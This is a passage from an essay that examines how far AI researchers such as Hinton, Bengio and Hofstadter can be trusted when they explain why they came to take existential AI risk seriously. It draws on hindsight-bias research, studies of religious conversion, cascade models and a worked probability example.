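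FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication of the second experiment and two failures. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reports the success, which had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome has about a two in three chance of rating it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the paper reporting the later one concludes that the original experiment does not replicate well.

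Hindsight may distort a researcher's memory of an old forecast even though nobody yet knows when human-level AI will arrive. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2025 attempt to repeat some research on hindsight bias, describes an earlier finding that people's memories of their own estimates can shift after they learn facts about other things of the same kind. Seeing what language models can do might therefore make researchers remember their old timelines as shorter than they were. The timeline Hinton remembered in 2023 was, if anything, slightly shorter than the one he had given in 2015.

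Hindsight could also make the old view look more careless than it was. In 2020, the trend that led to ChatGPT was only one of several directions AI might have taken. Now it looks obvious, and a researcher who ignored it then seems to have done so on purpose. This is some reason to discount Bengio's harsher remarks about having looked the other way, but not to dismiss them, because he also remembers feeling uncomfortable, and hindsight about how AI developed would not produce that memory.

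Some revision of this kind is reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. If the first four draws produce two of each colour, the chance that the fifth will be blue is 50 percent. If the fifth is blue, that is some evidence that the urn contains more blue balls than red, so it is reasonable to say afterwards that blue had been more likely than it seemed. GPT-4's success was similarly evidence that existing methods had been more promising than most researchers believed, but it can't show that they should have known this earlier.

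People can also remember their earlier expectations as further from the outcome than they were. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (2026) reports that after the 2024 American presidential election, Kamala Harris's voters remembered being more confident that she would win than they had been, and Donald Trump's voters remembered being more pessimistic than they had been. People may adjust the memory to fit their feelings, since a defeat hurts more if one was sure of winning. Someone badly shaken by ChatGPT might for the same reason remember having been surer that such machines were far away. That may be why Bengio remembered a more definite timeline in 2023 than he had been willing to give in 2018.

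### What sociologists learned from religious converts

Sociologists of religion have a similar problem, because a convert's own story is often their only evidence of why the person converted. In the 1970s James Beckford studied how Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain described their conversions. Their organisation teaches that people reach the truth by patient study, and members tended to describe gradual intellectual progress with little sudden emotion. In churches that expect believers to be born again, people more often describe a crisis and a sudden change. David Snow and Richard Machalek argued in the early 1980s that converts rebuild their life stories around what they now believe, leaving out some events and reinterpreting others. They warned researchers not to treat these stories as simple evidence of what caused the conversion.

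Scientists, like the Witnesses, belong to a community that admires careful study, so they can be expected to describe weighing evidence, whether or not that was what changed their minds. People may also draw on their new outlook to explain their old one. Those who worry about AI have long said that others dismiss the danger because it is embarrassing or inconvenient to believe in. By 2026 Bengio was describing his own past as "motivated cognition". He may well be right, but he might not have chosen that term if he had not joined the people who use it.

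The comparison with religious converts is imperfect. No organisation taught Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter how to tell their stories, and their accounts share little beyond an outline of long timelines and surprise. Hinton talks about copying connection strengths between computers, Bengio about deliberate reasoning, and Hofstadter about analogies. Scientists also leave more papers, talks and interviews than most religious converts do, so others can check at least part of what they say.

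### The people whom nobody asks

Interviewers ask researchers to explain their earlier views only when they have publicly changed their minds. They ask LeCun and Ng why they are not worried, and both answer with their current arguments, which may not be what first persuaded them. Interviewers don't ask researchers who quietly stopped joking about the risk in 2023, or who lost interest in the question and moved to another field.

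Reporters also choose famous people, who are unlikely to be typical. In the cascade model, Ann speaks first and has nobody to follow. If a reporter interviewed only Ann, she would truthfully say that she had judged for herself, but the reporter would learn nothing about the thousand people who came after her. Hinton and Bengio were among the people others in deep learning followed. Even if most of the field had been copying its leaders, interviews with those leaders would make the field look full of independent thinkers.

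Public accounts may also overrepresent people who judged the risk independently, even if everyone who gives one is honest and remembers perfectly. Someone who dismissed the risk on good evidence and then saw better evidence has an interesting story and a reason to tell it, while someone who dismissed it because colleagues did, and stopped when they did, may have no story to tell.

### How much silence proves

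No leading convert says that he dismissed existential risk because his colleagues did. This is only weak evidence that the converts judged for themselves, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that of 200 converts, 100 judged for themselves and 100 followed others. When they explain their old view, 80 of the followers don't mention following anyone, because they never noticed it or prefer not to say so. Of the independent judges, 95 don't mention it either, and the other five mistakenly credit their colleagues, much as some of the students did with the word pairs. Followers then make up 80 of the 175 converts who don't mention following anyone, or about 46%, compared with 50% of all the converts.

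Altogether 175 people are silent on the point, and 95 of them, or about 54 percent, were independent. Before hearing the explanation, a listener would have given each convert a 50 percent chance of being independent. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so it is very weak evidence of independence.

An admission of having followed others would be much stronger evidence than a denial. Of the 25 people who say they followed others, 20 really did, so a listener should raise the chance that the speaker did from 50 to 80 percent. An admission counts for more because, although followers seldom make one, people who judged for themselves have even less reason to say they followed others.

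Interviewers could learn a little more by asking people directly whether others had influenced them. If a third of 100 followers said yes, roughly the share of students who accepted the suggestion about the word pairs, 67 would still deny it. If 95 independent judges also denied it, a person who denied being influenced would have about a 59 percent chance of being independent. Interviewers might raise that figure further by asking whose opinion the person had respected most at the time and what that person had thought about AI risk, because people can answer such questions by remembering facts, without having to recognise an influence.

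### Which testimony deserves more weight

Records made before a person changed their mind cannot be distorted by hindsight or a new outlook. Khatchadourian's report on Hinton, Krueger's comment on Bengio and Mitchell's account of Hofstadter are all of this kind. They show what someone believed more reliably than why, since even a reason given to a reporter at the time could have been only a plausible guess. Future records could be more useful if researchers who dismiss the risk today wrote down their reasons, whose opinions they trust, and what would change their minds.

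An admission is more credible when the speaker has something to lose by making it. Hinton gained nothing by telling Bostrom that he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet", and Aaronson did not make himself look brave by admitting that he had waited for GPT-3. Bengio's remarks about motivated cognition, however, supported the argument he was making at the time, so they deserve less weight than an equally unflattering remark from 2015 would.

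Details help most when an outsider would not have guessed them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a person's report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what observers could work out from a general description. Almost anyone could guess that ChatGPT surprised an AI researcher, but few would guess that Hinton began to doubt the brain's superiority because his own experiments failed. Colleagues who worked on his brain-like methods at Google could also help check this claim by saying when he became discouraged. If he became discouraged only after he had begun to warn people about AI, his discouragement can't have been the reason he changed his mind.
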